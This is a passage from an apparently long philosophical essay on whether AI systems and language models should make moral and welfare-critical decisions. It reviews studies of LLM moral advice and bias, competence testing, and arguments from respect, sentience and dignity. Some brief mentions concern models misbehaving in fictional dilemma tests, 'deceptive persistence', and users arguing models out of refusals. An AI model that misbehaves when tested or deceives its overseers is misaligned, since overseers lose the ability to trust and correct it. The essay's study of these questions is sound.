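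The word "perceived" in the title limits the paper's claim to how people judged the advice. An early version, quoted in Scientific American, went further and claimed that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Ratings from the public can't establish that, because readers who could reliably tell which of two pieces of moral advice was correct would have little need for the column.

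Writing style may also affect how people judge a model's moral reasoning. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above human reasoning when they didn't know the source. But the human answers came from university students, and the study used only ten pairs of answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent superiority to the way it writes.

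Researchers at the Wharton business school, including Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke, tried to remove this advantage. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they took 20 of Appiah's published answers and gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing to imitate. In the resulting paper, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), people who didn't know the source preferred the AI's advice in 53.7% of dilemmas, close to an even split. When they knew the source, they preferred the AI's advice in only 27% of dilemmas, but this rose to 47% once they could see how good the advice was.

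So a language model can write moral advice that people like about as much as advice from Appiah, a well-known ethicist. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the advice is right. Appiah's answers can't settle that, because ethicists often disagree, about principles as well as cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied, such as respecting the patient's choice and avoiding harm, and said which response was right. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

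### Decisions that turn on the wrong features

Researchers can detect a model's mistake without knowing the right answer if the model changes its answer for no good reason. Cheung, Maier and Lieder did this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They first gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would bring a better overall result, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning that they usually favoured doing nothing over acting.

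A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question. A model with this bias would lean towards telling a daughter to continue her father's life support if she asked whether she should stop it, and to stop it if she asked whether she should continue. No moral theory treats the wording of her question as relevant to the decision, and the people in the study didn't share the bias.

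The team also compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to find the cause, and the results suggested that the bias comes from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That would make the bias a limit of competence, since a company can change its training. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier warns people not to rely uncritically on a model's advice just because it sounds compelling, and cites the comparison with Appiah as an example of how compelling it can sound.

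Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers. They concluded that the layout of the options had distorted earlier findings about models' moral views, making those findings invalid. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested the equivalent of the tenant's foreign-sounding name by running nine models through 50,400 trials of four dilemmas, varying protected attributes of the people involved. All nine models showed significant biases, though the favoured groups differed from model to model.

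### Whether larger models judge better

Greater capability reduces some biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on everyday judgements and decisions, and found biased behaviour in between 17.8% and 57.3% of situations. Larger models showed up to 39.5% less bias, and more specific instructions reduced it by up to 14.9%. These were general errors of judgement, not moral ones. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) also points out that some mental shortcuts serve people well, so a model without them may make worse decisions.

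The trend is harder to interpret for moral decisions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) tested 52 models on a well-known set of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. Larger models were generally closer to human preferences, but newer versions of a model were not always closer than older ones. The table shows how strongly people and most models in the GPT-4o family preferred one group to another. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means always saving the first group.

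| Preference | People | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | above 0.5 |
| Law-abiding people over lawbreakers | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Younger people over older people | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The models differ from people on every line, but they aren't obviously worse. Many ethicists would agree with the model that nearly always saves a human before a dog, and with the one that gives less weight to age. Moving closer to the human figures would make the models match popular opinion more closely, but it might also make their moral judgements worse.

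A newer model's advice can also reflect a different moral outlook instead of applying the old one better. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A utilitarian would call this progress, but someone who thinks people have rights against being sacrificed would not.

### Testing for competence instead of imitation

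Most tests aren't designed to distinguish moral judgement from imitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers mainly measured whether models match human verdicts on carefully prepared scenarios. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that benchmarks define moral competence differently, and so lead to different conclusions about the same abilities.

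A prepared scenario leaves out most of the irrelevant detail that a model would have to sort through in a real case. A test question might say that a nurse has promised a patient not to tell his wife about his diagnosis, and include only the facts that bear on that promise. In a real file, the promise might appear on page 14, among notes about parking and meals. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities: spotting the relevant features, weighing them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when important information is missing.

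One study compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on the usual scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. This weakness fits the earlier finding that models rate feelings well when someone mentions them but seldom bring them up unprompted. It is the most worrying result for anyone who wants a computer to decide real cases, although all six models are now well over a year old and newer ones may do much better.

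In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, propose a more systematic way to test for this. They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). To tell the two apart, they recommend both adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of competence.

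In the tenant's case, an adversarial test might present a file that looks like a hardship case, except that the tenant has plenty of money. A model that had only learned to be lenient when a file contained the word "illness" would still give her two months. A confirmatory test might remove one consideration at a time and check whether the decision shifts by a sensible amount.

Competence matters even to someone who cares only about results, because a model that imitates good answers may fail on cases unlike those in its training. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of allocating organ transplants. It quotes the team's view that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

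The proposal also faces two difficulties that better engineering won't remove. First, moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral, so a tester has to know which changes ought to matter. Second, people in different societies disagree about which ones do, and companies sell the same model to all of them. A tester can show that a model responds to the features she considers relevant, but not that she chose the right ones.

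Brophy (2025) argues in *Black Box Deployed* that older standards for artificial moral agents assumed that people could inspect a machine's workings, which they largely can't do with a language model. He proposes ten functional criteria instead, including agreement with moral norms and sensitivity to context. A system could meet these criteria without being a moral agent in the sense of someone who acts for moral reasons and can answer for their actions.

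### Whether trained values carry over

A computer that decides welfare-critical cases will eventually meet a situation its training didn't cover. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) examines how well the values of older Claude models carry over to such situations. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well, and on documents about the company's "constitution", a statement of how Claude should act and why.

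Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. The model that had practised giving advice seems to have learned something more general, because giving advice is quite different from facing temptation.

But these were older models, and the clearest gain was on a single test with made-up dilemmas. A hospital couldn't assume from this that a model which behaves well in testing would also do so on its wards.

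Even when values carry over perfectly, somebody has chosen them. *Governing AI through character* (2026), a study of Anthropic's public texts, says they allow Claude to disagree open-mindedly and to refuse harmful requests, but classify other disagreement as misalignment or deceptive persistence. The company has already made many of the judgements through its choice of principles, labels and thresholds. Moor wanted people to keep control of basic values, but the people who control them here are a company's staff, not the patients or tenants whose cases the model might decide.

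### The argument from right reasons

Some philosophers argue that even a system that passed every one of these tests wouldn't be exercising moral judgement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) made this case against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They offered two objections meant to hold however much the technology improves.

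*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out one argument that a machine can't exercise moral judgement. The argument is that a machine could do so only if people could reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules, and nobody can, because however subtle the rules are, following them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases.

Danaher replies that a machine can learn from examples without anyone writing down the principles. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise faults Purves, Jenkins and Strawser for relying on an outdated, rule-based picture of AI. This reply was reasonable in 2015 and is much stronger now that language models handle moral questions without a list of rules. It defeats this argument that they can't exercise judgement, though it doesn't prove that they do.

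The second objection survives that reply, because it concerns why a machine acts and not how it works out what to do:

1. Anyone who makes life-and-death decisions ought to make them for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires attitudes, such as believing that something counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines don't have such attitudes.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting machines make life-and-death decisions, even if they decide as well as people do.

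To support the first step, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe soldiers who kill only legitimate targets but do it for the wrong reasons or without moral feeling. One is a racist who is glad of the chance to kill people he hates, and another is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war.

The racist is a poor comparison because we are disturbed by his motive, which a machine doesn't have. The sociopath is a closer one, but part of our unease about him is surely a fear of what he will do when nobody is watching, which is a worry about reliability. If an army knew that he would never harm a civilian, much of the objection would disappear, though perhaps not all of it.

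Young (2022) argues in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* that real soldiers sometimes act from hatred or revenge, so the fair comparison is between a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons and soldiers who probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Young thinks the machine is morally preferable. Danaher uses numbers to illustrate the trade-off between acting for good reasons and choosing the right target. If a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine does so 5% of the time, using the soldier means 15 more wrong targets in every hundred.

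Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede more than their conclusion suggests. They accept that a machine's lower error rate could outweigh their objection. They also accept that the objection would count against a landmine that could spare civilians but not against an ordinary mine that blows up anyone who steps on it, even though they agree that the first mine would be better at sparing civilians. Their objection is therefore a limit of principle, but it is one reason among several and not a prohibition.

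### The argument that ethics is personal

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks the trouble lies in the nature of ethics. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it says, and sleeps soundly.

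Most readers will agree with Sparrow that Adam's thinking is shallow, but nobody would say the same of a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage interest. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that anyone could do the sum for the borrower, whereas Adam's decision is essentially his own. If Adam comes to think it was wrong, he, not the app, will feel the remorse.

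Sparrow argues that moral advice from machines has no authority, because we give weight to such advice partly for the life the adviser has lived, and a machine has no such life. He also argues that a machine can't face an ethical decision of its own, because we can't make sense of guilt blighting its existence or forgiveness transforming it. He doesn't deny that machines can act in ways that have better or worse consequences, or that show people more or less respect.

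The example is weakened by the fact that Adam would be just as shallow if he rang the real panel of ethicists and obeyed them. His fault is handing over a decision he should have made himself, which reveals little about what the app lacks. Sparrow can fairly say that this is reason enough for Adam not to delegate, but it doesn't show that no machine could ever judge well.

The argument also fits some decisions better than others. The man in the coma is Adam's father, and it matters that Adam decides. A judge, however, should decide as any fair judge would, and if she falls ill, a colleague can take over the case. She may feel remorse if she jails an innocent man, but her capacity for remorse doesn't make the verdict correct. Sparrow's view therefore suits Weizenbaum's example of the therapist, whose client values the relationship with one particular person, much better than his example of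 the judge.

### The argument from sentience

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the most direct argument for a permanent limit. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks us to picture creatures that behave exactly as moral people do but feel nothing. A woman tells one of these zombies that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, and it steps off. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. Her argument runs:

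1. Moral agents act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz writes that an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She allows that people can sympathise with a kind of pain they haven't felt. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is like in general. She also rejects Moor's distinction between machines that can identify and solve ethical problems for themselves and full ethical agents, which also have consciousness and free will. She thinks that nothing could identify and solve ethical problems properly without being sentient.

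The argument depends on its third step, which Jen Semler rejects in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised. Semler defines a moral agent as a being that can act intentionally, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and she argues that none of this requires conscious experience.

The example of the zombie standing on a woman's foot shows why her view is plausible. The zombie's reason to step off is the woman's pain, not any pain of its own. Suppose it steps off because she is hurt, would have stayed put if she were only pretending to be hurt while rehearsing a play, and watches where it treads from then on. It is then responding to exactly what makes standing on her foot wrong. Véliz would say the zombie still doesn't care. But Véliz's opponents can ask what caring would add to its response, beyond the feeling she has already stipulated it lacks.

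Véliz cites psychopaths to show that intelligence doesn't bring morality with it, but this example doesn't help her much either. Psychopaths are often clever and lack remorse, but they feel pleasure and pain, so they are missing something other than sentience in her sense.

Véliz also wrote that reasons can never "convince" an algorithm to change the goal its programmers gave it, and that a chess program with moral objections could at least switch itself off in protest. That was a fair description of most algorithms in 2021, but language models now refuse requests on moral grounds, and users can sometimes argue them out of refusing. Véliz could reply that this behaviour is only a product of training. But then no behaviour could count as evidence against her view, which would depend entirely on the claim that valuing requires feeling.

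Semler argues that the AI systems of early 2025 had no mental states, so they couldn't act intentionally, and that they showed only minimal moral competence. She also thinks it wrong to delegate moral decisions to them even if they are reliable and accurate, because that turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. On her view, if a program sentences someone in place of a judge, the sentence is merely something that happens to him, not something another person does to him.

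Her objection also sets a limit in principle, but it would no longer apply if a machine became a moral agent. A critic can answer that the court acted when it adopted the program, and that people can judge that act. This is true, but nobody chose this man's sentence, since the court chose only a policy.

### What would change the answer

Evidence from better models matters more for some of these gaps than for others. Models already give acceptable answers to the dilemmas that researchers usually set, and people like the reasons they give. Whether models respond to the right features, and keep doing so in unfamiliar situations, is an empirical question, and progress there is real but uneven. Anyone who opposes delegation because of this gap is objecting to a limit of competence, and should be willing to drop the objection if models start to do well on tests with buried details and reworded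 questions.

No such test would settle whether a machine is a moral agent, because philosophers disagree about what to look for. Under Semler's standard, researchers could one day discover that a system has the right capacities, but under Véliz's they would first have to show that it feels something, which good conduct can't establish. Sparrow suspects that if a machine could ever show real remorse, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. Semler and Véliz also disagree about what "agent" means. Semler holds that a being can do wrong without being responsible for it, while Véliz thinks that being a moral agent just means being responsible for what one does.

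Someone could accept that no machine is a moral agent and still want one to decide the tenant's case if it made far fewer mistakes than the staff. A critic who rejects this position has to explain what the tenant would lose by getting the right decision from a machine that had no moral reasons for making it.

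## Respect for the person the decision is about

Weizenbaum would say that even if the program decided the tenant's case correctly, the housing association would have treated her as less than a whole person. The rule against treating people this way is P1 in Buchanan's summary, and Buchanan thought the entire book presupposed it. Weizenbaum barely defended it. McCarthy associated it with the encounter groups then in fashion, where people met to share their feelings. Weizenbaum answered that it was "simply a statement of fact" that treating an individual as less than a whole person dehumanizes him.

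A bus driver who sees a passenger only as a fare takes a very narrow view of her, but she has no grounds for complaint. To support his conclusion, P1 must therefore specify when a narrow view of people wrongs them.

### The surgeon's detachment

Weizenbaum accepted that everyone has to take a clinical attitude towards other people in many situations. He worried about professionals who can't drop it afterwards. Many surgeons, he wrote, spend years seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, and come to see them as nothing more. Eventually they see everyone that way, including themselves. He offered no evidence of how common this is, but the example commits him to the view that having a human in charge does not guarantee any regard for the patient. Buchanan quotes a similar complaint from his book, that physicians had become "mere conduits between their patients and the major drug manufacturers".

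Suppose a patient can choose between a cold surgeon who loses two patients in a hundred and a warm one who loses six. Most people would choose the cold one. They might still think he ought to see his patients as people, but they wouldn't accept a higher risk of death for it. This counts against the claim that no benefit ever makes up for treating someone as less than a whole person. Weizenbaum's best answer is that an operation can succeed without the surgeon's regard, whereas in therapy the regard may be part of the treatment. That answer limits the claim to fewer jobs than he wanted, and it is still an open question whether judging is one of them.

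Weizenbaum feared that machine therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. This is a prediction about what patients will come to believe, and it would be false if they left a machine therapist with their self-respect intact. P1 could still be true in that case. A clerk who throws away an application unread wrongs the applicant even if she never finds out.

### Voting and other anonymous treatment

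Buchanan objected that we sometimes want others to treat us as anonymous entities, as in voting. An official who counts ballots takes no interest in who cast them, which protects the voter. Marking exam scripts without names protects students in the same way.

Courts also have an impersonal ideal, the rule of law, under which a defendant can hope that it won't matter which judge she gets or whether the judge likes her. D'Amato opened his article on computer judges by asking whether the law itself can ever govern a society, or only the people who apply it. He doubted that anyone could tell from a judgment whether the law or the judge had determined the result, since judges are very good at putting whatever result they prefer into legal language.

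Unlike a ballot paper, an anonymous examination can decide someone's career, so high stakes alone don't make anonymity wrong. Anonymity seems to be wrong when it hides facts about the person that bear on the right answer. An examiner doesn't need to know about a student's bereavement to judge whether her proof is valid, but the tenant's illness matters a great deal to whether the association should evict her. On this reading, P1 forbids people to ignore facts about a person that ought to affect the decision.

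That rule is sensible, but a program can follow it by taking the illness into account, so it supports only a limit of competence. To establish a limit of principle, Weizenbaum would have to show that the tenant is owed something more than a decision that weighs the right facts about her, and he never spelled out what that was.

### Susienka's argument from recognition

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, has tried to say what it is. Susienka is a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, and her central concept is recognition respect, which she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It is the respect we owe to someone simply as a person, whatever their merits. A judge can think very little of a burglar's character and still owe him this. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

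1. People have a claim to recognition respect when someone makes a high-stakes decision about them.
2. Recognition respect then requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, by endorsing it for this particular person with an awareness of what it will mean for that person's life.
3. AI cannot bear moral weight.
4. So leaving a high-stakes decision to AI denies the person recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

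Her examples include sentencing someone to life in prison and refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment. She is mainly concerned with people who already have duties to the person affected by the decision, as a doctor has to a patient or a judge to a defendant. She distinguishes her worry from the more familiar one about who is accountable for a machine's mistakes, because hers applies even when the machine makes no mistake.

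Few people would deny the first premise. The second is the most original part of the argument and the easiest to attack. Suppose a hospital ranks patients for kidney transplants by a points formula that puts one man last. A committee chose the formula years ago, and nobody today endorses his ranking in particular. The hospital arranged it this way so that no doctor could favour a patient she liked. The man is unlucky, but it is hard to see that anyone has failed to respect him as a person.

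Susienka considers a similar objection, that sending everyone to an AI court would treat them all as moral equals. She replies that it would treat them all the same, but no judge would recognise any of them as a human being of equal worth in a vulnerable position. By her reasoning, the kidney patient has lost something too, though perhaps something worth giving up for a fair list. That position is consistent, but it means that hospitals impose this loss for good reasons without any computer, and that the loss can't be as grave as "human dignity" suggests.

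Susienka's third premise depends on the dispute over whether a machine could be a moral agent. She accepts that many AI systems are agents in a rudimentary sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she denies that they can take up a responsibility, because they have no self-consciousness or emotions and don't share our vulnerability. Even if a machine could take up a responsibility, she adds, we might still be wrong to give it to something that lacks the obligations we have to one another. This would be a limit in principle. However, a judge has no special relationship with a defendant until the state gives her one by appointing her. Susienka would need to explain why the state couldn't do the same for a machine that met all her other conditions.

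Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics. She writes that it would judge her by her zip code or her parents' actions, when she deserves a judgement about her own case. This objection is strong against a risk score that uses a handful of facts about a defendant, but weaker against a language model that reads the whole file. Human judges also rely on what they have learned from earlier defendants. Susienka goes too far when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A patient deciding whether to have an operation would want to know that nine in ten people like her survive it.

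The weight matters most to people when they receive bad news. A father who learns that his daughter's treatment will stop wants to hear it from someone who understands what that means and is willing to stand behind it. A doctor could do this after taking advice from a program if she made up her own mind, but not if she were only reading out the program's decision. Susienka's argument therefore supports the distinction this debate draws between taking a program's advice and delegating the decision to it. Susienka also explains better than Weizenbaum did why the distinction should matter when both lead to the same answer.

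### The dignity of those who hand decisions over

Weizenbaum had asked what lobotomy does to the surgeon as well as the patient. Susienka's second argument is about a similar harm to the people who stop making the decisions. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that every adult should take part in forming the values a society lives by, and that democracies start to break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility". She argues that if AI infers our preferences from our data and acts on them, we may stop seeing ourselves as responsible for what our society does. We would also lose the abilities that responsibility requires through disuse, and so live in a way that falls short of our dignity.

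Her best illustration comes from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who must impose a severe sentence on the woman in front of her has to consider whether it is too harsh. A program could apply the same law to a thousand people without anyone having to consider that question. The state supreme courts that struck down caps on damages show the value of having someone in the legal system who can object. D'Amato recognized part of this problem in 1977, when he admitted that judge-made law would stop changing under computer judges.

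This argument is weak when applied to individual cases, though. If a program would acquit an innocent man and a judge would convict him, he shouldn't go to prison so that the judge can keep exercising her moral judgment. The argument is stronger for whole institutions. A country might reasonably keep human judges, even if they were somewhat less accurate than a program, because without them it would be slower to notice that its laws had become cruel. Susienka offers no measurements of how quickly people lose these habits.

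She considers human sign-off as a compromise but doubts it would be enough. Reviewers have little incentive to disagree with the machine, and an organisation that bought it to save time won't want them to. A judge who approves sixty recommendations in a morning signs each one without feeling the burden of making the decision.

### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, regardless of current law. She leaves the choice of cases to public deliberation, but expects them to be those that affect our liberty, health and relationships.

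She cites for support the philosopher John Tasioulas, who argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that how we reach decisions matters apart from how good the results are. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), despite the article's title. Huq examines the main justifications for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none supports it in general. He thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually deal better with worries about discrimination and due process.

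Huq and Susienka disagree about what people are entitled to. If the tenant is entitled only to a sound decision reached fairly, then Huq is right, and a good enough machine can provide it. If she is also entitled to have one of the people who govern her face her and decide, then no machine can provide that, however well calibrated. Susienka argues for this second entitlement with some success, since many of us feel that we would owe the tenant a hearing from somebody. But that feeling doesn't show that a human must also make the final decision.

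Susienka seems to think the tenant could waive this right, since she says she doesn't want to prevent people from having AI judges if they want them. A right that people can waive is much easier to defend than a ban, because it imposes nothing on a tenant who prefers the machine.

The right also brings practical problems. The landlord may want the program to decide while the tenant wants a person. Since the right is supposed to protect whoever has most at stake, the tenant should probably choose. But if the program can answer today and the human hearing is fourteen months away, she has little real choice. An authority that wanted to save money could formally keep the right while letting the queue for hearings grow.

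### The impartial machine

The reply most often associated with Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, is that people who face prejudice from human officials may prefer to take their chances with an impartial machine. McCorduck had her own reasons to feel this way. In *The Male Gaze* (McCorduck, 2019), a chapter of her memoirs, she recalls people telling her that graduate school wasn't for her because she would only get married, and that her typing speed was the most valuable thing she brought to an organisation.

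This is the strongest reply to Susienka because it uses her own premises. The man who valued McCorduck for her typing was a human decision-maker, but he gave her no recognition respect. By the second premise, he also bore no moral weight, since he never considered what his view of her would mean for her life. Susienka's argument therefore gives people in McCorduck's position no reason to prefer such a man to a machine, and at most a reason to want a man who respects them and considers how his decisions affect their lives.

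McCorduck later gave up half of the reply. She writes that she had "naïvely imagined" AI as neutral and free of sexism and other bigotry, and adds, "How wrong I was." Programs learn from tens of thousands of human decisions, including the bigotry in them. Susienka's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict who will reoffend. It wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than black defendants. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and much of the dispute is about what fairness means.

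But the reply holds as long as the machine treats people better than the officials they would otherwise face, even if it isn't perfectly impartial. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 20 of every 100 eligible immigrants and 10 of every 100 other eligible applicants, while a program wrongly refuses 12 and 4. Immigrants are twice as likely as others to be wrongly refused by the office and three times as likely by the program, so by that measure the program is more biased. Yet an eligible immigrant has a better chance of getting benefits from the program. If she only wants her benefits, she should choose it, though she could still fairly complain about the gap.

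An office staffed by clerks keeps one advantage over a program, because a clerk's prejudice affects only the people who come to his desk, and they may find a fairer clerk at the next one. If every office in the country uses the same program, an applicant it treats badly has nowhere else to go. This is a good reason to keep the option of appealing to a person, even for applicants who would rather start with the program.

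Susienka grants that people who have faced a pattern of bias might prefer an AI judge, and that using one may sometimes be the best option available. But she objects to making this a policy, because she fears that every such use makes it less likely that anyone will hire and train more people or do the slow work of making officials fairer. She's probably right about the incentive, but reform could take twenty years, and an applicant needs a decision this month. A government that denies applicants an AI judge for the sake of better officials later should at least be hiring those officials.

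The same reasoning applies when the human decision-maker is hurried. A magistrate who spends three minutes on each case can't bear much of the moral weight of the decision, so a defendant judged by a program that read the whole file would lose little recognition and might get a fairer result. A defendant waiting in a cell because no magistrate is available would lose even less. Buchanan warned in 1976 that people could take Weizenbaum's view so far that even the worst human decision-makers seem better qualified than the best programs. The arguments from respect don't justify going that far, because they are arguments for a kind of human attention that the worst decision-makers don't give.

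### What people think of machine decisions

McCorduck's reply is partly a claim about what people would choose, which psychologists can test. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked having machines make these decisions, even when the results were good. Their aversion was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. The aversion was hard to eliminate, but limiting the machine to giving advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce it.

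This fits the arguments from respect quite well, since people objected even when the outcomes were good and cared whether the machine could feel. It also fits the simpler explanation that someone who thinks a machine can't really think will expect it to make mistakes later, whatever it did in the case she just read about.

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia studied courts in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In two experiments, ordinary people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing, and when people could understand its decision. So part of what people want from a human judge is the chance to speak and a reason they can follow. A machine can offer both, so that part of the fairness gap is a limit of the machine's competence.

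Attitudes also depend on what people know about the machine's work. In the 2026 study that compared GPT-4's advice with Kwame Anthony Appiah's, people who knew which advice came from the AI became much more willing to prefer it once they could see how good it was. But a reader loses nothing by asking for advice and can ignore it, while a person awaiting sentence can't ignore the court's decision, so the change may be smaller there.

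Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some of their legislators with AI. She reads it as a sign of how far trust between people has fallen. The poll also suggests that the aversion to computer decision-makers isn't fixed and may depend a good deal on who currently holds the job. If most participants trust judges and a minority has good reason not to, the average will show a preference for human judges and hide the views of that minority, who are the people McCorduck had in mind.

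None of these results could show that machine decisions are disrespectful, because people can feel comfortable or offended whether or not they have been wronged. But if defendants generally felt that a machine had heard them properly, it would be harder to argue that it had denied them recognition, because recognition depends partly on what the person experiences.

### Robots and the care of the elderly

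Caring for old people is a harder test of these arguments than judging defendants, because the human alternative is often missing and old people may want the regard itself. Weizenbaum argued about this with McCorduck and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum after they published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. His review in the New York Review of Books, *The Computer in Your Future* (Weizenbaum, 1983), quoted at length the book's description of a "geriatric robot". The robot bathes and feeds its owner and wheels her into the sun, but the best thing about it is that it listens. It asks for the same stories again and again without tiring of them, and it isn't hoping to inherit her money. According to the passage, human caretakers ought to do all this, but "humans grow bored, get greedy, want variety".

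Weizenbaum answered that such a robot would systematically lie to old people by telling them that it understood and enjoyed their stories. He was just as scornful of the book's "mechanical" doctor. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had cited English studies in which many patients were more comfortable and candid with a computer terminal than with a physician, whom they saw as disapproving. Weizenbaum agreed that many patients preferred computers to doctors and that schoolchildren preferred them to teachers. He complained that nobody asked what was wrong with the doctors and teachers, or with their working conditions, that made people prefer computers.

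That December, the paper printed an exchange of letters in which Feigenbaum and McCorduck called the geriatric robot an obvious "sendup" and offered to build Weizenbaum a program to help him recognise jokes. Weizenbaum replied that people could and would build such machines, and that the robot fitted naturally into the world the rest of their book described.

Even if the passage is a joke, it makes a serious point about motives. A daughter who visits for the inheritance gives her mother attention without regard, whereas a robot doesn't stand to inherit. But the alternative to the robot may be a daughter who loves her mother and is exhausted. A robot that did the lifting and washing could leave that daughter with the energy to listen.

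Robert Sparrow, who argued that machines cannot be moral, had earlier written about care with Linda Sparrow. *In the Hands of Machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that robots can't meet old people's social and emotional needs, and that almost every care task involves those needs. For example, a carer who helps someone dress also keeps them company. The Sparrows expected that even if robots could take over some chores, care homes short of money would use them to cut staff, and residents would see fewer people. They also thought it unethical to replace real social contact with an imitation.

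Their prediction about staff is plausible, and its outcome is the opposite of the one in the exhausted daughter's case. The same lifting machine can give an old woman more human company or less, depending on who decides how to use the hours it saves. Requiring care homes to provide a minimum number of hours of human contact would protect residents better than banning the machine.

The objection to deception is sound, but it doesn't apply to everyone who talks to a machine. A resident with severe dementia may believe that the robot loves her stories, and her family should be uneasy about that. But a resident who knows what the robot is and enjoys talking to it has not been deceived. In *This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019), McCorduck tells a story about Andrei Yershov, a Soviet computer scientist who tried out DOCTOR at Stanford in the 1960s. He knew he was typing to a computer, and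 he began to tell it his worries about his wife and children while a group of embarrassed students looked on.

McCorduck returned to robot carers in *The Male Gaze*, describing a dispute from 2014. Louise Aronson, a geriatrician, had suggested that robot carers might be a good thing, and Sherry Turkle objected that they only simulate caring about us. McCorduck thought the objection raised interesting questions, including how often humans simulate caring too. But she noted that it left out who would do the work and how many human carers a society could afford.

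Weizenbaum would say that a rich society can afford human visitors and has chosen not to provide them. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to blame the society, but not to take the robot away from a woman who has no other visitors. She would then have neither the human company she deserves nor the robot. She could, however, fairly resent a council that counted the robot as a visit.

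## Responsibility when a computer decides

When a computer decides someone's case wrongly, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Weizenbaum raised this problem in a 1972 article, four years before his book, warning that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'".

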